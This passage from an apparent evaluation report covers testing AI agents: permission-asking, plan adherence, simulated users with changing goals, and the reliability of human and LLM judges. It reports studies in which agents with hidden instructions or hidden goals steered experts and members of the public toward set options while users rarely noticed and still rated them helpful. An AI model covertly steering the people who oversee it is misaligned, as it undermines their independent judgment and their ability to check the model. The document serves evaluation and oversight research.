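| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 47.5% | 4.2% |
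| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the best agreement score, but in practice it asked less often than any other model except GPT-OSS-20B.

Pochampally does not claim a cause for the drop. The sandbox hid the proposed action, changed the response format and left out any mention of permission, and any of these could explain it. Some of the drop may be harmless, because an agent that chooses its own action may choose one that needs no permission, such as using the Trash. The judgements still had some predictive value, since each model used the proposed tool more often in the scenarios where it more often judged that it should act.

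The benchmark's scenarios are also invented, and 13 of the 24 pairs meant to vary the stakes or reversibility changed something else too, such as whether the task could succeed. Excluding those pairs reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes from 41.7 points to 12.0 and increased Opus 4.8's from 65 to 100. The students agreed only modestly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 across all four responses. This weakens the scores for agreement with the students' labels, but not the comparison between judging and acting, which doesn't use those labels.

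When an explicit policy determined the right decision, the three models Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time. They made no mistakes on 17 decisions adapted from τ-bench's retail tasks, where they had working tools. A company can therefore probably reduce the problem by stating which refunds need approval, instead of relying on the agent to judge when to ask.

### Do agents follow their own plans?

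Oota and colleagues also measured plan adherence, which matters if people approve plans before an agent starts work. They had their three models write a plan for each task and then carry it out one step at a time. The models could see the plan, but nothing forced them to follow it. Software removed any text that didn't describe an action and matched the remaining steps to what the agent did. It counted the plan as followed only if every step occurred in the stated order, but allowed extra actions in between.

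| Benchmark | Kind of task | Plans followed, across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 12% to 25% |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a text simulation | 22% to 27% |
| Mind2Web | Recorded web tasks | 28% to 45% |
| WebArena | Working copies of websites | 42% to 68% |

The agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Part of this decline is expected because a plan with more steps has more chances to fail an all-or-nothing test. An agent that kept to each step 80% of the time would complete 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. This effect accounts for most of the decline on Mind2Web, but on ALFWorld the rates for two of the three models fell much faster.

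The exact percentages are not very reliable. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the software agreed poorly with two human annotators (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), and the annotators' agreement with each other was little better, at 0.35. People evidently find it hard to judge whether an agent has followed a plan, at least when the plan is in ordinary language.

Departing from a plan can also be sensible, as it was for the web agents that revised theirs. On ALFWorld, keeping DeepSeek-V4-Flash to its plan helped, but the way software organised the work helped more. The agent succeeded on 48% of tasks when nothing enforced its plan, 56% when software made it follow a plan without revising it, and 84% when software divided the task into subgoals and coordinated the work on them. Trying several plans and keeping the best result reached 92%, though that method allows more attempts.

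A plan's quality on paper was almost unrelated to whether the agent succeeded. An LLM judge graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation with success never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek's step-by-step plans scored 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time, while the plans it wrote when it could try several scored 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Most of the average grades were above 2.4, which limits how strong a correlation could appear, so a stricter judge might find a stronger one. Even so, a manager who approves a good-looking plan isn't necessarily approving what the agent will do.

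### Better open-loop tests

Open-loop tests are still useful because they are safe, cheap and repeatable. Closed-loop tests in the real world lack all three advantages, and simulators have problems of their own. According to Wang and colleagues, testing one driving model in a simulator takes hours, and the same model's score can vary by about five points between runs. An open-loop test is also enough to reject an agent that would pay claims the policy plainly forbids.

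Scoring that accepts more than one answer is less unfair to agents that take a different route. *WebCanvas* (2024) gives a web agent credit for reaching the necessary intermediate states, whichever actions it used. Overly strict matching can reject correct actions even when agents act for themselves. In Pochampally's sandbox, a rule that required every argument to match accepted 59% of the calls to the proposed tool that it could check, but two reviewers who judged a sample estimated that 94% and 96% of calls did what was intended.

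Short simulated continuations deal with the more serious problem, that the agent never meets the results of its own choices. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, test a planner in two stages:

1. The planner makes a four-second plan from a real recorded scene. A simple simulation carries it out, scores it and notes where the car ends up.
2. The planner plans again from several artificial scenes, prepared in advance, that show the road from positions around the place the human driver reached. Some are up to two metres to the side, and others are further ahead or behind.

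The final score is

s = s₁ × Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where s₁ is the score from the first stage, sᵢ is the score from artificial scene i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A scene gets more weight the closer it is to where the planner's own first plan ended. A planner that drifts to the left is therefore judged mainly on whether it can recover from being too far left.

Across 83 planners, this score explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. It required one-sixth as many simulator interactions as a closed-loop test. But the closed-loop scores came from eight-second simulations, so the study doesn't show that the method predicts performance on a long drive or a real road.

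Testers at a refund desk could do something similar without graphics. They would take an archived case, stop it halfway and write several ways it might have continued: the search returns two kettles, the payment system times out after sending the money, or the customer denies saying the kettle was damaged. They would give the most weight to the continuations that the agent's proposal made likely. They could also make matched pairs, as DelegationBench does, by changing one fact in a case, such as the purchase date, and checking that the decision changes only when it should.

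These additions don't replace a closed-loop test. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which the surroundings react. For the refund agent, the second test could run in a sandbox with working copies of the order and payment systems. The agent also needs a customer who replies to its messages, which is harder to reproduce than the software because real customers may not behave as testers imagine.

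## Can varied users and changing goals be tested in advance?

Testers usually simulate a refund agent's customers in a sandbox by telling a language model to play a person with a particular request. These simulated users are cheap and can make the same request a thousand times, but real customers forget details and change their minds. The evidence so far supports using simulated users to find an agent's weaknesses, but not to predict how often it will succeed with the public.

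### Five ways in which requests vary

The section on reliability covered the mildest kind of variation, rewording a request without changing its meaning. The kinds below change what the agent should do, or how hard that is to work out.

| What varies | Example | What a good agent does | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | One customer wants her money back, another a new kettle | Follows each customer's preference, and serves curt customers as well as polite ones | Keep the task fixed and change the simulated customer |
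| What the request leaves out | "My order's broken, please sort it out" | Looks up what it can and asks about the rest | Remove a detail from a complete request |
| When constraints emerge | The agent offers a replacement, and the customer says she moves house on Friday | Revises the plan and respects the constraint from then on | Hide constraints, and reveal each one when a plan breaks it |
| The goal | A customer who wanted a refund decides to exchange the kettle for a toaster | Drops the old goal but keeps whatever still applies | Change the goal partway through |
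| Whether the request stands | The customer finds that the kettle works after all | Stops, reverses what it can and reports what it can't | Withdraw the request before the payment step, and again after it |

Removing a detail from a request is a fair test only if the detail changes the right answer. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) check this in *Beyond Oracle Communication* by running the request with and without the detail. In one shopping task, 14 products fit a request for black jeans under $20 in a certain cut and size. When "options that fit my budget" replaces the price limit, 25 fit, so an agent that doesn't ask about the budget could buy the wrong pair. The check resembles DelegationBench's matched pairs, except that software confirms that the right answer has changed.

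None of the three benchmarks described below includes a user who withdraws a request entirely. Agarwal and colleagues inject the message "cancel my request" into some of their simulations, but they treat it as an attack and measure how much it reduces the agent's success at the original task. An agent that obeyed would presumably lose points. A refund desk would have to write its own withdrawal tests, which should include a customer who cancels just after the money has been sent.

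### A traveller changes the destination

Suppose an agent is arranging a long weekend in Rome. It has just booked a refundable hotel when the traveller writes that her sister has moved their reunion to Milan. Over its next seven turns, the agent does the following:

1. It searches for flights to Rome.
2. It tells the traveller that it will switch the trip to Milan.
3. It searches for hotels in Milan.
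4. It runs the same search again.
5. It books a hotel in Milan.
6. It searches for flights to Milan.
7. It books one.

It never cancels the hotel in Rome.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal | 2 |
| Turns until its first tool call for the new goal | 3 |
| Turns until it meets the new goal | 7, or never if the goal includes cancelling Rome |
| Tool calls that repeat an earlier one | 1 of 6 |
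| Tool calls that still serve the abandoned goal | 1 of 6 |

This agent would pass a test that checked only for a hotel and a flight in Milan, although the traveller is now paying for two hotels. Testers therefore have to check what remains of the old goal as well as whether the agent met the new one. The fastest recovery is also not always the best. If the Rome hotel had been non-refundable, the agent should have used a turn to tell the traveller so before booking anything else.

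### How much of the plan should survive

A change of goal shouldn't change the whole plan. In 2006, Fox and colleagues addressed this in automated planning with the idea of plan stability, which *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (2014) describes as a measure of the difference between an original plan and a new one. A simple version counts the steps that appear in only one of the two plans, so a lower count means a more stable plan.

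After booking the hotel, the agent still had to book a flight to Rome, reserve parking at the traveller's home airport, book a cat-sitter and put the dates in her calendar. It could respond to the news about Milan in three ways.

| Response | Old steps kept | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the news | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Cancel the Rome hotel, book a hotel and flight for Milan, and keep the rest | 3 of 4 | 4 |
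| Cancel the Rome hotel and plan a Milan trip from scratch, on different dates | 0 of 4 | 10 |

The most stable plan sends the traveller to the wrong city, so stability is worth measuring only among plans that meet the new goal. The amount a plan changes should be compared with the smallest change that would meet that goal, which is 4 here.

Software that starts from the existing plan usually preserves more of it, though the difference isn't always large. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) tests a travel planner that works this way. After an attraction closed, it kept 81% of the itinerary, while planning from scratch kept 35%. The paper also compares both methods with an ideal planner, which changes as little as possible without making the trip much worse. In that comparison, the travel planner kept 68% of the previous plan and planning from scratch kept 67%. The ideal planner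 kept only 70%, so 68% was close to the best possible.

Repairing a plan can also be the wrong choice. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which repair kept 86% to 92% of an itinerary and replanning kept 57% to 65%. The best repair method succeeded at least as often as replanning, except that the strongest model did better by replanning when several things went wrong at once.

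### Announced changes in AgentChangeBench

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first benchmarks to test agents on goals that change during a conversation. It has 315 customer-service tasks (50 in banking, 100 for an airline and 165 in retail). Each task lists the user's goals in order and assigns the user one of five personas, such as an impatient business customer or a suspicious customer who demands proof that the service is secure. The simulated user moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after a helpful step from the agent, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

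The benchmark has four measures:

- **Task success** is 0.25 × communication + 0.45 × actions + 0.30 × behaviour, where behaviour means keeping to the rules and instructions for the task.
- **Tool efficiency** is 0.6 × the share of tool calls that work + 0.4 × the share with valid arguments.
- **Redundancy** is the share of tool calls that duplicate another within three turns, or that call the same tool too many times.
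- **Recovery time** is the number of turns from the change of goal to the agent's acknowledgement, its first relevant tool call and the outcome.

Rana and colleagues count an agent as having recovered from a goal change if it acknowledges the change and doesn't transfer the user to a person. Their results on tasks with changing goals are now out of date, because newer models have replaced all three models they tested.

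| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: task success | 59.5% | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Airline: changes recovered | 92.2% | 79.2% | 48.6% |
| Airline: redundancy | 13.5% | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| Retail: task success | 50.7% | 79.6% | 51.3% |
| Retail: changes recovered | 88.0% | 89.5% | 53.5% |
| Retail: redundancy | 89.1% | 65.4% | 66.5% |

The measures will stay useful for longer than the scores, but they need careful interpretation. GPT-4o acknowledged more of the airline changes than Claude did and still did worse on the tasks, so noticing a change is not enough. The agent that left the Rome hotel booked would count as having recovered, while an agent that rightly passed a difficult case to an employee would not. The success score gives partial credit, so an agent that took every correct action and communicated perfectly would score 70% even if it failed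 every check on its behaviour. On some of the new task sets, the success score was between 40% and 60% even though no task passed outright.

Many of the changes are also easier to handle than a change of mind. In the published example, a customer asks the bank to unlock a card and then disputes a $149.99 charge. The customer still wants both things done, so the agent only has to handle them in turn. The simulated users also often announce the switch. Rana and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add changes that users only imply.

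### Unannounced changes in Drift-Bench++

At the other extreme, the simulated users in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Drift-Bench++, often begin with an incomplete or mistaken request, and they don't say when their goal changes. A change can add or drop a requirement, replace one (Milan instead of Rome) or switch to another task. The agent can discover the change only from the user's later answers and objections.

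Users also run out of patience. A typical user starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each proposal she rejects, while the agent's searches don't reduce the total. Some changes become possible as patience runs down. Others happen because the agent asks about a subject and the user reconsiders, as people do when a travel agent asks whether they really want to fly on a Sunday.

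The benchmark counts a success as *earned* if the agent found out every requirement the request left hidden, from the user or from its own searches, before its final submission. If the agent succeeded without finding them all, the success is *inferred*. For example, a shopping agent's success is earned if it asks about the budget and then buys suitable jeans, but inferred if it happens to pick a cheap pair.

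One of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, the Self-Evolving Playbook, keeps a list of the user's requirements, checks each proposal against the list and learns from earlier conversations which questions were useful. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, it got these results on retail tasks:

| | Goals fixed | Goals can change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall success | 86.4% | 71.4% |
| Earned | 69.3% | 36.5% |
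| Inferred | 12.6% | 30.9% |

The last two rows don't add up to the first because they leave out tasks in which nothing was hidden. Overall success fell by 15 points, but earned success fell by 33. The share of successes the agent had earned fell from about 85% to 54%. A company that looked only at the overall rate would miss how much more often its agent succeeded without knowing everything the customer wanted.

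Part of this fall follows from the definition. A change can add requirements or make an earlier answer obsolete, so the agent has more to find out, and a single gap turns an earned success into an inferred one. An inferred success still gives the customer the right result, but it is a weaker reason to expect the right result next time.

Zhang and colleagues also examined failures that followed a change in the right answer, to see whether the agent's final submission would have met the previous goal. For the same method, it would have in 74% of such failures in retail, 42% for an airline and 8% in online shopping. The retail figure may exaggerate how many agents missed the change, because the retail tests check for the actions that a goal requires. An agent that finished the old job, noticed the change and then failed at the new one would probably still count as having met the old goal.

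Recovery time was misleading because it included only the agents that recovered. On retail tasks, agents that weren't allowed to ask questions took 3.0 turns to recover from a change, compared with 5.6 for the Self-Evolving Playbook. But when the right answer changed, the agents that couldn't ask succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 61% for the Self-Evolving Playbook. A pilot should never report recovery time without the success rate.

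Follow-up questions help agents most when a request has several faults. When each airline request had one fault, agents that couldn't ask questions succeeded 47% of the time, while agents that asked simple follow-up questions succeeded 55% of the time. With four faults, the rates were 7% and 47%.

### Constraints that emerge during planning

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a fixed goal but reveals constraints only when it proposes a plan that breaks them. Its 307 household tasks include getting the wrinkles out of a suit. If the agent proposes an iron, it may learn that there is no iron in the house, or that the user is worried about tools that get very hot. In the main test, each task had an average of about 20 hidden constraints from the household and 22 from the user. The agent keeps revising its plan until the plan breaks no constraints, it runs out of turns,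 or it goes two turns in a row breaking only constraints it already knows about.

LLM judges also rate each plan on whether it is safe, would achieve the goal and uses tools sensibly. A plan has to do well on all of these to count as correct.

| Model | Plan met every constraint | Plan was also good enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
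| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |

These models are no longer the strongest, but the gap between the columns shows that a plan can satisfy the constraints and still be poor. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten models tested at satisfying constraints, yet most of its plans that did so were too poor to count. An agent can accommodate one objection after another until it has a plan that nobody objects to but that doesn't work. Testers who only count broken constraints would give that plan a good score.

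Models also broke constraints that had already been revealed to them. Across the ten models, 18% of tasks ended early because the agent did this twice in a row, breaking no other constraints either time. At a refund desk, such an agent might offer a Tuesday collection to a customer who has just said she works on Tuesdays. These failures are easy to count and would probably be very irritating for customers.

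The set-up is harder than most conversations because the agent can't ask about constraints in advance and few customers have 22 of them. So it is better for comparing agents than for estimating how often an agent would fail.

### Success across groups of users

An average success rate can hide poor results for some users. The success rate in the worst-served group and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups help show them. Zhang and colleagues gave the same retail tasks to five kinds of simulated user, drawn from a psychological classification of decision-making styles. The Self-Evolving Playbook succeeded with 78% of dependent users, 71% of rational, 64% of intuitive, 49% of spontaneous and 43% of avoidant ones.

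The average is 61%, the worst group is at 43% and the spread is 35 points. The headline figure of 71.4% is for rational users, who are the second easiest to serve. Much of the spread follows from the users' settings. Dependent users reveal up to two details per answer and have extra patience. Avoidant users have less patience than average and refuse to answer half of the questions they could answer. Zhang and colleagues say these are stress tests, not estimates of how common each type is.

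Spread can also arise by luck. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with everyone, and testers try it 20 times with each of five groups, the worst group will score about 70% on average and the spread will be about 20 points. Agarwal and colleagues report success rates of 50% and 100% for different personalities on the same task, but their whole experiment had only 19 simulations. In AgentChangeBench, success ranges from 43% for suspicious users to 58% for curious ones, but each persona had different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. (Its recovery rates by persona are unusable, because the table and the text disagree. For the easily distracted user, one gives 58.5% and the other 90.7%.)

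### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, with three people for each task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

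The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all the details at once, stayed polite and rarely blamed the agent when something went wrong.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o playing the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

More capable models didn't reliably imitate people better, and neither did four models trained specifically to do so. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

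In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 31% of the American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated user, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs.

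Selection partly explains the result for the hardest tasks. An agent that fails a task five times out of five may just have been unlucky, and would probably do better on a sixth run even with the same simulated user. Selection doesn't explain the shortfall on the moderate tasks, and that error is more worrying for a company about to widen an agent's authority.

Tests with simulated users also missed differences between groups of real users. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although the lower figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between countries were smaller and not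 statistically significant.

The agent in Zhou and colleagues' study would not necessarily do 14 points worse with real customers than with simulated ones, because the participants in both studies were acting. They had a sheet describing someone else's problem, and a person who overlooks a line on the sheet can make the agent fail. Real customers can forget things too, but they know what they want. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24%. With simulated users, the figures were 40% and 49%.

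The scoring is another reason for doubt. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches the expected one. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that failed this check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. These figures imply that the participants' judgments differed from the check's results in nearly half of the conversations.

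Simulated users also make mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checked whether they followed the test's instructions and found a breach in nearly a quarter of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. For example, a simulated customer might volunteer an order number it was supposed to withhold, making the task easier than intended. Testers should read a sample of transcripts to catch such errors before blaming or crediting the agent.

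### Scripted changes and real ones

Scripted tests are useful because they can be repeated. A company can run the same test before and after every update, with the same customer changing her mind at the same moment. It can also stage rare and expensive events, such as a withdrawal one second after payment, without waiting for them to happen in real use.

Critics can reply that a script contains only what its author thought of. People change their minds because of a price, a delay or something the agent said, and they may announce the change, hint at it or assume they already mentioned it. AgentChangeBench mostly tests announced changes, and Drift-Bench++ tests unannounced ones. Neither shows how often each happens with real customers.

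There is some evidence that the scripted categories are realistic. Zhang and colleagues analysed 16,596 conversations with several user messages, collected over ten weeks from a commercial agent platform. They used two language models to find messages in which the user corrected, clarified or changed a request. Among the conversations on which the models agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user wanted and what they had communicated, and all four types of change occurred. The conversations with a mismatch also needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores. But the models sorted messages into categories the researchers had already chosen, so the results show little about changes that fit none of them.

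A company running a pilot has a better source because the customers in shadow mode are real. Their conversations with employees show which requests they change, when, and in what words, and testers can reproduce those changes in the sandbox. The match is imperfect because the customers were responding to an employee, and an agent that asks different questions will prompt different changes.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the agents still rank in the same order. Testers who brought a real errand, such as a return they needed to make, would avoid the problem of working from an instruction sheet. Some changes of mind will still first appear when the agent is serving the public, which is a good reason to have a person keep approving payments for a while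 after the agent has passed every scripted test.

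## How far can the people and models who judge plans be trusted?

Every measure in a pilot depends on the judgment of people or models, such as an employee who approves an agent's payments, an adjudicator who settles a disagreement, or a language model that grades a trajectory. These judges may be bad at telling good plans from poor ones. They may also just adopt the agent's answer if they have already seen it, and a recent trial suggests that experts do this far more often than they realise.

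### Anthropic's trial of 50 analysts

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) is a randomised trial that measured how often experts adopt an agent's opinion when a coin flip has determined that opinion. Fifty analysts who practise causal inference (using data to work out what caused what) spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

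The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices, each between two defensible options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare how farms changed after enrolling with how other farms changed | Compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences |
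| Farms covered | Those that enrolled | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, which was enough to decide whether the programme met the board's threshold.

A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had a hidden instruction to argue honestly for that option, and to abandon it if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected this, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

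The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the analysts would have chosen that option 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

Many analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. The agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But when an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, which was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

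The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, which its opinion moved by 17 points (p = 0.069, not statistically significant). However, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but it makes sense that the choice of method and measure would largely determine the answer.

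**Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.** Yet 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately and were asked for their reasons, not where those reasons came from, so they weren't necessarily hiding the agent's influence. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because both options were defensible.

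The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The most obvious objection is that they told the agent to take sides, but an ordinary agent would also push every analyst in the same direction. KIberblick reports that the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs when they left out the instruction.

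The agent still seems to have been useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 6% of the analyses done with the agent had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. That comparison is weak because, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the group without the agent was 11 people who had chosen to work without it. Still, an agent can improve people's work while making their choices useless for evaluating the agent.

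Neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected Anthropic's analysts from the agent's influence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more resistance among experts. In that study, 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with an agent's help. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often left part of the test unfinished so they could break the task down and check the agent's work. Expertise may help people find errors, but Anthropic's analysts were choosing between options that weren't errors.

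### A coin flip would pass the pilot

If a pilot had used these analysts' choices as its reference, the agent would have had an agreement rate of 86%, the same as the refund agent in shadow mode, and a much higher kappa, 0.72. But the agent's choices were determined by coin flips, so the score would have measured how persuasive the agent was.

If a person sees the agent's plan before choosing, their choice can't serve as an independent reference, even if they are an expert and give good reasons for it. Asking people whether the agent influenced them won't fix this, because their own accounts of how much they relied on AI are incomplete (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

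The agent's influence on reviewers is a problem mainly for data from the stage when a person approves every action. An approval at that stage is much weaker evidence than a match in shadow mode. A rejection is more informative because the reviewer made it despite that influence.

Anthropic's trial can't show whether experts would also accept a clearly worse plan, but a September 2026 experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues offers closer evidence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Two of the three advisors had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. These two advisors multiplied the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight, and between 76% and 87% of participants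 still called them helpful. However, the participants were members of the public, not experts, and these advisors were set up to mislead them.

User satisfaction is no substitute for an independent reference either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded goods for volunteers. Volunteers whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as the others did (4.06 against 4.05), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Similarly, a customer may thank the refund agent without knowing that the policy entitled her to more.

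### Keeping the human choice independent

The cleanest design hides the agent's plan from the employee, as shadow mode does. Making the plan optional to view isn't enough, because the employee could still see it. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, for example, the AI's advice could be reached by scrolling.

Hiding the plan becomes impractical once employees have to approve the agent's actions. Instead, the employee can record a choice, which the software locks before showing the agent's plan. The employee may then change the decision that goes to the customer, but evaluators have to use the locked choice as the reference rather than the revised one, because Anthropic's analysts often abandoned opinions they had already formed. Deciding first takes longer than clicking "approve", so a company might require it on a random sample of requests.

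The company can also randomise whether employees see the agent's plan. Suppose software hides the plan on a random half of 400 requests, and employees agree with the agent on 86% of those requests and 96% of the rest. Seeing the plan then added about ten percentage points of agreement. Adjudicators who don't know which plans were hidden can grade all the decisions. The agent's influence was helpful if employees made better decisions when they saw the plan; otherwise, they deferred to the agent without benefit.

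For discretionary cases, the company could go further and copy Anthropic's design by flipping a coin to decide which of two acceptable plans the employee sees. Comparing how often employees choose a plan when they saw it with how often they choose it when they saw the alternative measures their deference directly. The company has to be happy to carry out either plan, since a real customer gets the result.

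Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest also changing the agent so that it gives the best argument for each option or asks for the user's view before offering its own. This might make reviewers think harder, but their choices would still not be independent of the agent.

### How well people pick the better plan

People who judge plans independently must also be able to recognise a good one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied how much users took part in the planning and in the execution.

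Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes along the way, so the agent performed better on some tasks. But it didn't make people better at trusting the agent when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong. He and colleagues think plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part was also mentally tiring, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and made the plan worse on some tasks. A company can't assume that employees who edit an agent's plans will learn when to distrust it.

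Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested more directly whether people can recognise a good plan. Language models wrote two plans for each of 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help more. They then followed one of the two, assigned at random, using a calculator or a search engine. A plan counted as more helpful if its users answered more accurately and quickly, after a statistical adjustment for their skill.

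The researchers also had an agent built on GPT-4o follow every plan, and asked GPT-4o to judge which plan in each pair would help people more.

| How often the preferred plan was the one that... | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| ...helped people more, when people chose | 52% | 56% |
| ...helped people more, when GPT-4o chose | 59% | 56% |
| ...helped the agent more, when people chose | 55% | 49% |
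| ...helped the agent more, when GPT-4o chose | 53% | 54% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The third row is closest to what a manager does when approving an agent's plan, and people did only slightly better than guessing on it.

Some of this is noise. Each plan had only about seven human users on average, so the researchers will have mislabelled some pairs. In other pairs, the two plans may have been almost equally good, so even a perfect judge would not have scored 100%. The questions were also short and the plans all fairly sensible, whereas a manager may face plans with obvious faults. But noise doesn't explain why people preferred certain plans. They favoured short plans and plans that repeated the wording of the question, and neither feature predicted whether a plan helped. When they preferred the less helpful plan, they had often missed an unexpected flaw or disliked an unfamiliar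 method.

Participants did about as well with plans they had personally rejected as with plans they had chosen, so differences in taste don't explain the result either. A reviewer's overall impression of a plan is therefore weak evidence of its quality, and it is safer to ask reviewers specific questions with checkable answers.

### AI reviewers prefer AI-written plans

Experts can't grade thousands of trajectories, so most large evaluations use an LLM judge. These judges can do fairly well on web tasks, where they usually judge whether the agent did what the user asked. The judge developed for *An Illusion of Progress?* agreed with people about 85% of the time. That is enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to rank two agents a few points apart, because the judge may grade one of them more leniently.

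Aghzal and colleagues used GPT-5 nano both as their main web agent and as the judge of whether it and two rival models had succeeded. GPT-5 nano came out best, and it is hard to rule out that the judge favored its own work. The researchers checked a subset of the verdicts by hand, and the ranking may well be right, but when a model grades itself alongside others, its accuracy as a judge needs to be checked separately for each model.

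The clearest test of whether judges are lenient towards AI comes from physics. In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared human and AI plans for eight research projects that experts had devised. For each project, a researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and the mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote one too. All 32 plans used the same template, and ChatGPT corrected the spelling and grammar of the human ones. Four senior physicists and two newer AI models then scored the plans from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

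| Reviewer | Human-written plans | AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
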